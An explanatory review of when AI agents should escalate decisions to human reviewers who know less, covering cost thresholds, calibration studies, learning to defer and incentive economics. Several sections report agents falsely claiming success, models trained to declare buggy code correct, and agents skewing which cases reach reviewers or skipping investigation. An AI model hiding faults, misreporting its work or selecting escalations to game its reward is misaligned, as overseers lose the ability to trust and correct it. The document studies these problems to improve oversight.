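# When AI agents should escalate decisions to human reviewers who know less about the case

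## Who diagnoses, who reviews and what each of them knows

AI agents are systems that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, as well as producing text. They now do a good deal of work alone but escalate some decisions, which means handing them to a person. Escalation is harder when the person knows less about the case than the agent does. This gap arises because the agent has usually examined the case first, and the person often has no practical way to repeat the examination.

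Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a chief executive with no technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the company's login module to handle several requests at once. It then reads the codebase and finds a race condition (a fault that appears only when two operations finish in an unlucky order) in the code that keeps users logged in. The rewrite would expose the fault, and some logins would fail at busy times. The chief executive cannot see this in the code. If the agent goes ahead, the first sign will be a rise in failed logins and user complaints.

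When a case arrives, here a proposed change to the code, the agent first diagnoses it, meaning that it spends time or money examining the case to learn what kind it is. The agent then either acts or escalates the case to the reviewer, a human who decides it. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, a commercial service, several agents diagnose a proposed change by reading it against the whole codebase, then post the faults they find. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. The sample report in the documentation lists a race between refreshing a login token and logging out, which is similar to Tong's fault. The service neither approves nor blocks a change, so people still make the decision, but the agents determine which findings they see. A verification step removes findings that look like false alarms, and a customer can instruct the agents to post at most five minor findings and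 give only a count of the rest. Some such filter is hard to avoid, because a reviewer who read everything would be repeating the diagnosis.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) further divides the agent's part into three steps. The agent predicts the right decision, estimates the probability that its prediction is correct, and compares that estimate with a threshold below which it should escalate. The paper adds that whenever an agent acts, such as by making a tool call or committing a change, it also decides not to escalate, even if its output doesn't mention that option. The reviewer's queue therefore contains only the cases that the agent escalated.

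Asking a question is slightly different from handing over a decision. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) separates deferral, in which another decision-maker takes over, from clarification, in which the agent gets missing information and keeps control. Real requests often mix the two.

Medicine and economics have long studied escalation under the name of referral. A general practitioner treats the simple cases and sends the others to a specialist, and a junior lawyer may find that an injury claim needs a colleague with more trial experience. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, modelled a hierarchy in which production workers learn to solve the common problems and specialised problem solvers take the exceptional ones. *Referrals* (Garicano and Santos, 2004) points out that everyone in that model shares one goal. AI agents add a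 further complication, because the person at the top may know less about the case than the agent at the bottom.

### What the agent may know better

An informational asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant to the decision that the other cannot observe. Here, an AI agent "knows" something if the information is in what it has read or in its internal state, and can affect what it does.

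The agent's plainest advantage is knowing the facts of the case, since it has read the login code and the chief executive has not. This advantage comes from having done the diagnosis and doesn't depend on greater skill. An experienced engineer who spent a day with the same files might find the same race condition, and perhaps others. The gap in knowledge lasts because a day of an engineer's time is expensive, which is also why the company gave the job to an agent.

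The agent may also know more about the quality of its own proposal. For example, it may know that its rewrite of the login module would trigger the race condition, which is in the code whether or not anyone rewrites the module. The knowledge that Tong's model assigns to the agent is of this kind, about the proposal rather than the existing code. How much of it a real agent has depends on the feedback it gets while working. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) is useful on this point.

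*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* describes trials in which an agent worked inside a company's business-management software. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. The software returned an error immediately when a command was malformed, but gave no warning when the agent breached company policy. An agent in that position knows whether its code runs but may know little about whether the result is good.

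The third possible advantage, that an agent knows its own chance of error better than anyone else does, is the weakest. Many designs assume it, but the evidence is poor. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a second copy of each model to inspect the finished work and estimate the probability that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% against a true success rate of 35%, Gemini 3 Pro's 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's 61% against 27%. The estimates also barely distinguished successes from failures. Given one of each at random, they would rank the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

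An operator could correct for overconfidence alone by lowering every estimate, but this would not help if the estimates contained nothing specific to the model making them. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks and compared the replies with actual performance. The models largely agreed on which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model was confident and another was not, the difference barely predicted which would do better, after adjusting for one model being stronger overall.

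Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal activity or that of a different model reading the same question. On ordinary test sets, a model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. On questions where the two models' results differed, it gave an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematics. These were mostly small models, and a model can't necessarily report what a classifier detects in its internal activity. Still, the two studies are compatible. A model's internal activity may contain a little information about its own correctness that another model's lacks, with little of it reflected in the model's stated confidence. An operator with a good log of past cases could well estimate an agent's error rate better than the agent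 can.

### What the reviewer may know better

The chief executive knows the company's priorities, which can't be determined from the code. For example, a few failed logins may be tolerable if a launch depends on the faster login module, but perhaps not if the customers are hospitals.

Usage data suggest that people do keep this part of the work. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and the agent made about 80% of those on how to do it. A model produced these figures by reading the transcripts and attributing each decision, and making a decision doesn't prove that one knows more about it. But the report illustrates the kind of knowledge at issue with an accountant who has never used Python yet can tell the agent exactly which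 reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

The reviewer may also know things that nobody told the agent. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe two coding agents working for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Sometimes the agent can find the answer in old records, as when a purchasing agent looks up the longest acceptable delivery time in earlier orders. Sometimes only the manager knows it, and the agent can't tell whether the records contain the answer until it has searched them.

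This missing context can include technical facts, so the reviewer may know some facts of the case that the agent doesn't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified why people interrupt Claude Code. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, while a change of requirements accounted for 5%. Claude Code's users include many programmers, and a non-technical chief executive would presumably have less to add. Who knows more about a case depends a great deal on whom the organisation has chosen as the reviewer.

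Tong's model puts the two kinds of knowledge into one formula. The value of carrying out a proposal is

f(θ, ω) = Σ O_ω(o) · R_θ(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. O_ω(o) is the probability of an outcome given what the agent has found, and R_θ(o) is how much the human values it. In Tong's numerical example a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is giving way. If it goes ahead with a fast grab from the top shelf, the stack topples with probability 0.70 (which the operator values at −1000) and the item falls with probability 0.20 (−700). The remaining outcome is worth nothing either way, so the total is −840. On a sound shelf the same grab is worth +430. The robot knows which set of probabilities applies, the operator knows the values, and neither can work out the sum alone. A warning could join the two halves, provided that the operator believes it.

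Some escalations have little to do with who knows more. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes an agent that lacks information from one that lacks authority. An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" may not know which Sarah is meant or how much to give her. Even when it knows both, company policy may require a person to approve the payment.

### Honest error and misdirected reward

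An agent under-escalates when it keeps cases it should have sent to a reviewer, and over-escalates when it sends cases it should have kept. Either mistake can have two quite different causes.

One reason an agent escalates too much or too little is that it misjudges its own accuracy, so it applies a sensible threshold to a wrong estimate. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from the escalation rates of eight models how accurate each model took itself to be. In 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its accuracy. Averages can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini put its accuracy at 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low on loan applications and 27 points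 too high on toxic comments. Such an agent escalates too often on some tasks and too rarely on others, even when it isn't rewarded for either.

The other cause is a reward that favours keeping or escalating the wrong cases. An AI's "incentives" are whatever its training or deployment metrics reward. Training adjusts the model to produce rewarded behaviour more often. A deployment metric, such as the task completion rate, affects behaviour less directly, through developers, who keep the versions and settings that score well.

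Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that current metrics mostly favour going ahead. In the database tasks of AgentBench, a widely used test, the grader compares the final state of a table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation for plain question answering reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Neither argument shows how much of any particular agent's behaviour comes from the scoring.

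Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the effect of reward directly, on a task close to the login case. A small model reads a program and declares it correct or buggy. Because tests can confirm a bug but cannot prove its absence, the model receives a reward of b for any "correct" verdict, but receives r for "buggy" only if it supplies an input on which the program fails. If it finds such an input with probability p, the honest verdict on a buggy program brings an average reward of p × r, while the false one always brings b. One of their models began with p = 0.735, so with both rewards set to 1, it would average 0.735 on buggy programs by answering honestly and 1 by calling them correct.

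In the experiments, no model ended up bluffing when p × r was greater than b, while most models trained well below that point did. When the reward for bugs was raised so far that p × r was three times b, both code models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct programs buggy. The task has no human reviewer, but an agent trained this way would hide faults from a supervisor if the reward for bugs was too low, and raise too many false alarms if the reward was then increased too far.

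The same experiments suggest a way to tell the two causes apart. On a companion task in formal logic, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still recover the right answer after the model had stopped giving it. The information was still there, but because of the reward, the model's reports no longer reflected it. In an honest error, the information is missing or wrong, so a better reward for reporting can't make the reports accurate until the agent's estimates improve. The distinction is not always clear, because training can also cause honest errors. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* traces its agent's false reports of success to training that treats a task as done when the code runs.

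When one party knows more about the cases and chooses which ones to hand over, the selection can be skewed, which economists call adverse selection. An agent scored on completed tasks may keep a risky rewrite that counts towards its total and escalate a tedious one that does not. The chief executive, who sees only the escalated cases, cannot tell that the selection is skewed. Economists also use the term moral hazard for cases where someone makes less effort because nobody can observe it. An agent may skim the codebase if that earns the same reward as a thorough reading, and a reviewer may click "approve" without opening the file.

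## When escalation is worth its cost if the agent reports honestly

Suppose for now that the agent has no reason to skew its reports. It passes on what it found, gives its true estimate of how likely it is to be right, and escalates whenever that serves the company. It still needs a rule for deciding when escalation serves the company, because reviewers' time and mistakes both cost money.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the rule from two costs. A review costs c_l, mostly in labour, and a wrong action costs c_w, which is larger. A right action costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while escalating costs c_l for certain. Escalation is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

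p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If a review of the login rewrite costs $100 and a bad rewrite costs $400, the threshold is 1 − 100/400, or 75%. When the agent is 90% likely to be right, going ahead loses $40 on average, so a review would waste $60. At 60%, the expected loss is $160, so a review saves $60. The money already spent on diagnosis doesn't count, because it is gone either way.

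An operator can measure c_l fairly directly. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. But c_w is often a guess, and the threshold is sensitive to it. The threshold should be 50% if a bad rewrite costs $200 and 87.5% if it costs $800. For a $10,000 mistake it is 99%, a level of confidence few agents could honestly claim on a hard case.

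An agent sometimes needs a different confidence threshold for each verdict. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) sets these thresholds by letting the cost of an error depend on what the system predicted. If wrongly declaring the login code safe costs $400 and wrongly declaring it faulty costs $250, the agent needs 75% confidence to declare it safe and 60% to declare it faulty.

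### When the reviewer can be wrong too

So far the reviewer has always been right. Now let the reviewer err with probability h on cases of this kind, and let those errors cost as much as the agent's. Escalating then costs c_l + h × c_w, and the threshold falls to

1 − c_l / c_w − h.

With h = 0.10 and the same costs as before, the threshold is 65% instead of 75%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches the same result for a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. Its threshold is q − γ/L, where q is the chance that the stronger model is right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of a wrong answer.

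Escalation is worthwhile only if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the agent's by more than c_l / c_w, which is 25 percentage points in the login example. Even if c_l were zero, a review would do harm on average if the reviewer were less accurate than the agent. A chief executive asked to judge the code itself might do no better than a coin toss. Then h = 0.5 and the threshold is 25%, so the agent should nearly always decide alone or find another reviewer.

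However, h also depends on what the agent tells the reviewer. A chief executive who is asked only "May I rewrite the login module?" has little basis for a decision, but may decide well if the agent also includes a clear note about the race condition and the likely number of failed logins. A good report lowers h and so raises the threshold, which makes escalation worthwhile in more cases.

### What a biased estimate costs

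The agent can't observe p, so it has to apply the threshold to its estimate of p. If the estimate is too high by μ, the agent escalates when p + μ is below the threshold, which is the same as using a threshold lower by μ. An agent that is overconfident by 15 points therefore acts on every case where p is above 60%, although the right threshold is 75%. When p is 65%, it loses $140 on average by acting, where a review would have cost $100. If the agent is instead underconfident by 15 points, it escalates every case where p is below 90%, and when p is 85% it pays $100 to avoid an expected loss of $60.

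Both mistakes waste $40, because both cases lie ten points from the threshold. In general, the waste is c_w multiplied by the distance between the true probability and the threshold, so misjudging a borderline case costs much less than acting confidently on a case that is probably wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Shaikh proves an upper limit, set by the agent's miscalibration, on how much it can lose compared with the best policy, and concludes that operators gain more from improving calibration than from improving the rule for routing cases.

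If the bias is constant, the operator of the overconfident agent can set the nominal threshold at 90% and get the behaviour that a 75% threshold should have produced. The same correction would work if the agent deliberately inflated its estimates by a fixed amount. It fails when the bias changes from task to task, as GPT-5-mini's did.

### From rejecting a case to deferring to someone

The threshold is much older than language models. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two papers by C. K. Chow, one from 1957 on character recognition and one from 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections. A machine that reads printed characters can decline to name a blurred one. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises this approach as giving declining a constant cost c, so the machine should answer only if it is at least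 1 − c confident. If an error costs 1, this is the threshold derived above.

Chow assumed that the machine has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that this is usually false in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimated probabilities were far off. The rule also doesn't account for what happens to a rejected character. Presumably a person has to read it, and they may find it just as hard to read.

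In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) included the later decision-maker in the model. Their method, learning to defer, trains a system on the outcome of the whole process, including the decisions it passes on. They proved that the reject option is the special case in which the later decision-maker has the same expected loss on every case, as someone who never errs would. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Under the reject option, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

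Mozannar and Sontag give an exact condition for deferring when review adds no burden and all errors are equally bad. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case as the classifier's best answer is. Their training method adds "defer" to the possible answers and requires only a sample of the expert's past decisions.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training the classifier first, estimating its accuracy and the expert's separately, and comparing the two can fail when the classifier is simple. Suppose the expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary. If the classifier is trained alone to reduce its average error over both groups, it is likely to classify neither well. When it is trained together with the deferral rule, it leaves the larger group to the expert and learns the smaller one.

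Companies rarely retrain a language model for each person who might review its work, so an agent built on one usually has to make the comparison itself, case by case. It can choose wrongly if it relies on the reviewer's average accuracy. Suppose the agent is 60% sure of its answer to each of two questions: whether the rewrite will expose a fault, which the chief executive would get right half the time, and whether a few failed logins are acceptable this week, which the chief executive would get right 95% of the time. If escalation requires a 25-point advantage, the agent should keep the first question and escalate the second. If it knew only the chief executive's average accuracy of 72.5%, it would keep both. Keeping the second question has an expected loss of $160, while escalating it would cost $120 ($100 for the review and $20 for the remaining risk of error).

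According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the best rule does not defer wherever the model is most uncertain, and a threshold proved optimal for a single decision may not be optimal over a long series of actions, where an early mistake may be irreversible. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues for ranking outputs by how much a reviewer could improve them as well as by how likely they are to be wrong. The practical difference in its benchmark was modest. When reviewers could check a fifth of the outputs, the two rankings nearly tied on one of the main measures, and the advantage on the other depended on assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix.

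The reviewer's accuracy is also hard to estimate. If the agent escalates only hard cases, the reviewer's record across all decisions will overstate their accuracy on the escalated ones. The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 early papers on models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options and produce no text. They warn that when such a model escalates to a second AI judge, the judge may repeat the first model's confident errors, so escalation corrects few of them. A human reviewer may have different weaknesses from the agent, but can still inherit its errors by relying on its summary.

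### How eight language models chose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this choice, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The four main tasks were built from records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The recorded human decision counted as the right answer, so the reviewer in this experiment could not be wrong and the simple threshold applied without h.

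Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and an accuracy signal, such as a note that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It explained its reasoning in a sentence and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The signal indicated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, so the researchers could vary that figure and see how the escalation rate changed.

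Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, though several did so unevenly. A straight line fitted to each model's results gives an implicit threshold, the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, about 55% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so the line predicted escalation in more than half of cases even at a stated accuracy of 100%.

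In these trials nobody told the models what an error or a review would cost, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But GPT-5-mini's threshold implied that an error cost about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano's implied that it cost about eleven times as much. A company that switched from one to the other to save money would change how many cases reach its reviewers without deciding to. Model size didn't predict which model would be more cautious, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

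The researchers then removed the accuracy signal, so a model's escalation rate depended on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred that estimate by finding the stated accuracy that had previously produced the same escalation rate. Using this method, they found the overconfidence described earlier in 201 of the 304 combinations. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The method assumes that removing the signal changes nothing else, but a model might escalate more simply because it has less information.

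Overconfidence and caution were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but still escalated most of the time. An operator who measured only its calibration would expect it to escalate too little.

Next, the researchers tried to move two of the models to the 75% threshold by telling them that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, letting them reason longer before answering, or both. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the cost rule.

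| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither stating the costs nor adding reasoning had much effect on its own for Qwen3.5-9B. More reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out. Stating the costs helped GPT-5-mini even at its lowest reasoning setting, which still allows some reasoning. The conditions with extra reasoning used 50 cases each, compared with 250 for the others, so small differences in their results are weak evidence.

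Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the signal, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and escalate if the result exceeds 1. The examples covered three of the tasks, with cost ratios from 2 to 50. The model then followed the rule in about 100% of cases, including on the film task, which was not in its training.

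Without the signal, the same model scored about 84% on hotel bookings and loans. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually choosing something between 75% and 85%. The 84% score overstates how well it judged cases. Under the rule, any accuracy figure in that range means acting when an error costs two or four times as much as a review and escalating when it costs eight times or more, so the decision depends almost entirely on the cost ratio rather than the case. This usually gives the right answer at high ratios, because nearly every case should go to a reviewer. At a ratio of four, where the particular case matters most, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

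The gap suggests that following the cost rule is much easier to teach than estimating one's own accuracy. The rule is a short calculation that carries over to new tasks, but estimating accuracy requires evidence about the particular case, and the worked answers gave the model no practice in finding that evidence.

### Do newer models do better?

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also measures the same two abilities separately. Ten models could answer or decline exam questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining earned nothing, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ). That is 50% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 100. The models hardly changed how often they declined as λ rose from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence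 of 67% but still answered most questions under penalties that required at least 91%.

The researchers then applied the formula to the models' stated confidence instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, improved from −0.537 to −0.087, and all nine other models improved too. Software outside the model can evidently make that decision. But every corrected score on that exam was still below zero, the score for declining every question, because the models' stated confidence was far too high for the formula to compensate.

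Despite these results, confidence may still affect what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that in all four models it tested, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline. A model can decline the questions it is least sure of and still fail to decline more questions when errors become more serious.

The newest models have become better at admitting ignorance, at least on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Declining freely is not enough for a good overall score, which also rewards right answers, and Argon was not among the top three. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%, but Carbon had the best overall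 score. The test uses one fixed penalty for errors, so it doesn't show whether these models would become more careful if the penalty were higher.

The problem is harder for agents because they often have to judge their chances before they start. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 and 41. On a task involving login tokens, both models put their chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both would have gone ahead under a rule to escalate when confidence is below 75%.

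Asking an agent to think about its uncertainty may not help. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tested open-weight agents on 400 simulated episodes, some with missing, outdated or conflicting information. Agents that did well on the clean cases often failed to escalate the flawed ones. Some answered despite contradictory records, and some hedged without handing the case over. Prompt instructions about uncertainty sometimes made matters worse.

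Good calibration is possible on narrower tasks. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) used 37 datasets to test a commercial model that returns only probabilities. When the model chose among listed options, its probabilities were well calibrated. Its yes-or-no probabilities ranked cases well but needed a different cut-off for each task. At the standard cut-off of 50%, it missed half of the prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI system), although it nearly always gave them higher scores than harmless text. Tang and Zheng add that the confidence of such models becomes less informative on adversarial examples, where an operator would most want a warning.

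The gap between how well a model ranks cases and how accurately it estimates the odds is largest in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed unsuitable entries, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. Still, when a conjecture it settled was compared with one it didn't, the model had given the settled one a higher estimate about 71% of the time. That is well above the near-chance ranking that Kaddour and colleagues found in coding agents, though the task was very different.

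Some of this overconfidence comes from how the model chose the problems. If it keeps only those with high estimates, it will keep many that it happened to overrate. An agent that acts only when its estimate is above a threshold selects cases in the same way, so it will be wrong about those cases more often than you would expect from its average calibration.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found agents' stated confidence useful for ranking but too high to use as a probability. It recommends recalibration, which means replacing each stated figure with the success rate the operator has observed at that level of confidence. The model gave 17 of the 87 conjectures a chance of 75% or more and settled four of them. If each failure cost four times as much as a review, acting on all 17 would cost as much as 52 reviews, while escalating them would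 cost 17. After recalibration, the most promising sizeable group, the eight conjectures rated between 80% and 89%, would have a success rate of 37.5%. This is well below both the 75% threshold and the 65% threshold for a reviewer who errs one time in ten, so the agent should escalate all 87. Its ranking would still help mathematicians decide which to try first.

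## How far the agent should investigate before it escalates

The threshold rule treats the agent's estimate of its own accuracy as given. The agent gets that estimate by diagnosing the problem, which takes time or money, so it also has to decide how much to investigate. Investigating also creates the gap between what the agent knows and what the reviewer knows. Before the agent opened the login code, neither it nor the chief executive knew about the race condition.

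### What a diagnosis is worth

Suppose a review costs 1 and an error costs 4, the same ratio as $100 to $400 in the login example, so the threshold is again 75%. Before any diagnosis, the agent has a 70% chance of being right. Acting would cost 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 on average, more than a review, so the agent should escalate at once.

Suppose a diagnosis would sort the cases into two equally common kinds. The agent gets the first kind right with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.45. Acting on the first kind costs an average of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Acting on the second would cost an average of 0.55 × 4 = 2.2, so the agent escalates those cases for 1. The average cost per case is (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6, which is 0.4 less than escalating everything. The company should pay up to 0.4 for the diagnosis, or $40 in the login example.

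The whole saving comes from cases that the agent no longer escalates. If an agent starts at 0.45 and its diagnosis also moves it 25 points up or down, it ends at 0.70 or 0.20. It escalates either way, so the diagnosis is worth nothing.

The same calculation shows when to stop investigating. On the cases at 0.95, the remaining expected loss is 0.2, so another check can save at most that much. On the cases at 0.45, a second check might split them into equal halves at 0.85 and 0.05. The expected loss is 0.6 from acting on the better half and 1 from escalating the other, an average of 0.8. The second check therefore reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.8, so the agent should run it if the check itself adds a loss of 0.1 and escalate without it if it adds 0.3.

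These figures assume that the agent's confidence still matches its accuracy after the diagnosis. If the agent became 95% confident about every case while its accuracy stayed at 70%, it would act on all of them at an average cost of 1.2, and the company would have been better off skipping the diagnosis. In experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, extra reasoning had a milder form of this effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

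### When the findings cannot be handed over

In the example, a review costs the same before and after the diagnosis. That is correct if the reviewer has to examine the case from scratch either way. The agent's work then only determines which cases are escalated, and the company pays for two examinations of each one.

A diagnosis is worth more if the agent can hand its findings to the reviewer. Suppose examining the case makes up 0.6 of the review cost and deciding it makes up 0.4. A reviewer who can rely on the agent's findings only has to decide the case, so an escalated case costs 0.4 after the diagnosis. The average falls to (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3, and the diagnosis is worth 0.7 instead of 0.4. A diagnosis that costs 0.5 would therefore be worth doing only if the agent could hand over its findings.

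The chief executive can't examine the code, so they make mistakes without the agent's findings. Suppose they err in 20% of cases. The expected loss from escalating is then 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8, so an agent that hasn't diagnosed the case should act, with an expected loss of 1.2. If the agent diagnoses the case but doesn't share its findings, the expected losses for the two kinds of case are 0.2 and 1.8. These average 1.0, so the diagnosis reduces the expected loss by 0.2. If the findings enabled the chief executive to decide without error, the average would be 0.6 and the reduction would also be 0.6.

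A reviewer can often quickly check an agent's reason for stopping, but has to trust the agent when it reports that it looked carefully and found no problem. For example, an agent that has found a bug can attach an input that makes the program fail, and the reviewer can run it in seconds. An agent that has found no bug after a long search has nothing comparable to attach.

### Skipping the diagnosis

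If nobody can check how carefully the agent investigated, it may not investigate at all. Economists call this problem delegated expertise, after Demski and Sappington's article *Delegated Expertise* (1987). *Investment, rational inattention, and delegation*, which builds on their work, describes an agent who is better placed than the principal (the person the agent works for) to gather information about investments. Gathering it takes effort that a contract can't specify and may take months, and the agent often has trouble communicating the results.

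If an agent earns a bonus for each right action and nothing for an escalation, acting blindly on every case earns it an average of 0.70 bonuses per case. If it diagnoses each case and escalates the weaker half, as the company would like, it earns only 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Diagnosing cases and escalating honestly would therefore lower its reward even if diagnosis were free.

Penalising the agent for errors and reviews helps only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the diagnosis lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, for example through a training penalty on time or on the amount of text it generates. If the reward also reflects the company's full costs, diagnosing raises it by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it reflects only a tenth of those costs, diagnosing changes it by 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06, so the agent gets a higher reward by escalating with a blind recommendation.

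Rewarding an agent for recommendations that turn out to be correct doesn't ensure that it investigates. If 95% of rewrites are safe, an agent that always recommends approval will be right 95% of the time without opening a file. Köhler (2004), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts*, showed that paying experts when events confirm their recommendation is in general not the best contract, and suggests that the practice is common because clients don't know what it costs an expert to be more precise. Zerineio Valles (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, found that letting the expert choose from a menu of payment schemes works better than any single scheme, although the best menus often lead to inefficient decisions.

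An operator can observe an AI agent's effort better than a client can observe a consultant's, because logs record which files the agent opened, which tests it ran and how long it spent. But the operator can't tell from the logs whether the agent drew the right conclusions, and rewarding it for opening files would mostly lead it to open more files, whether or not they helped the investigation.

### Skipping a test to look able

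An expert may also avoid a useful test because running it looks like weakness. Dai and Singh (2020), in *Conspicuous by Its Absence*, modelled this for doctors. In their model, a doctor forms a hunch about whether a patient is ill or healthy, and more able doctors are right more often. The doctor can rely on the hunch or order a test that reveals the truth but burdens the patient. The patient and the doctor's colleagues cannot observe the doctor's ability or hunch, but the colleagues can see whether the doctor ordered the test.

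The doctor cares about the patient and also about reputation, because colleagues refer more patients to doctors they think able. Dai and Singh write the doctor's payoff as

φU + (1 − φ) · r · β,

where U is the patient's welfare, φ is the weight the doctor gives it, r is the value of being thought able, and β is the probability that colleagues assign to the doctor being able.

If everyone knew the doctor's ability, reputation wouldn't depend on the test. The doctor would test only patients whose chance of illness was neither very high nor very low, and an able doctor would test a narrower range of patients. Dai and Singh show that when only the doctor knows their own ability, the choice to test can reveal it only if the able doctor skips the test and follows the hunch while the less able doctor tests. Some patients whom the able doctor doesn't test would have been better off with the test.

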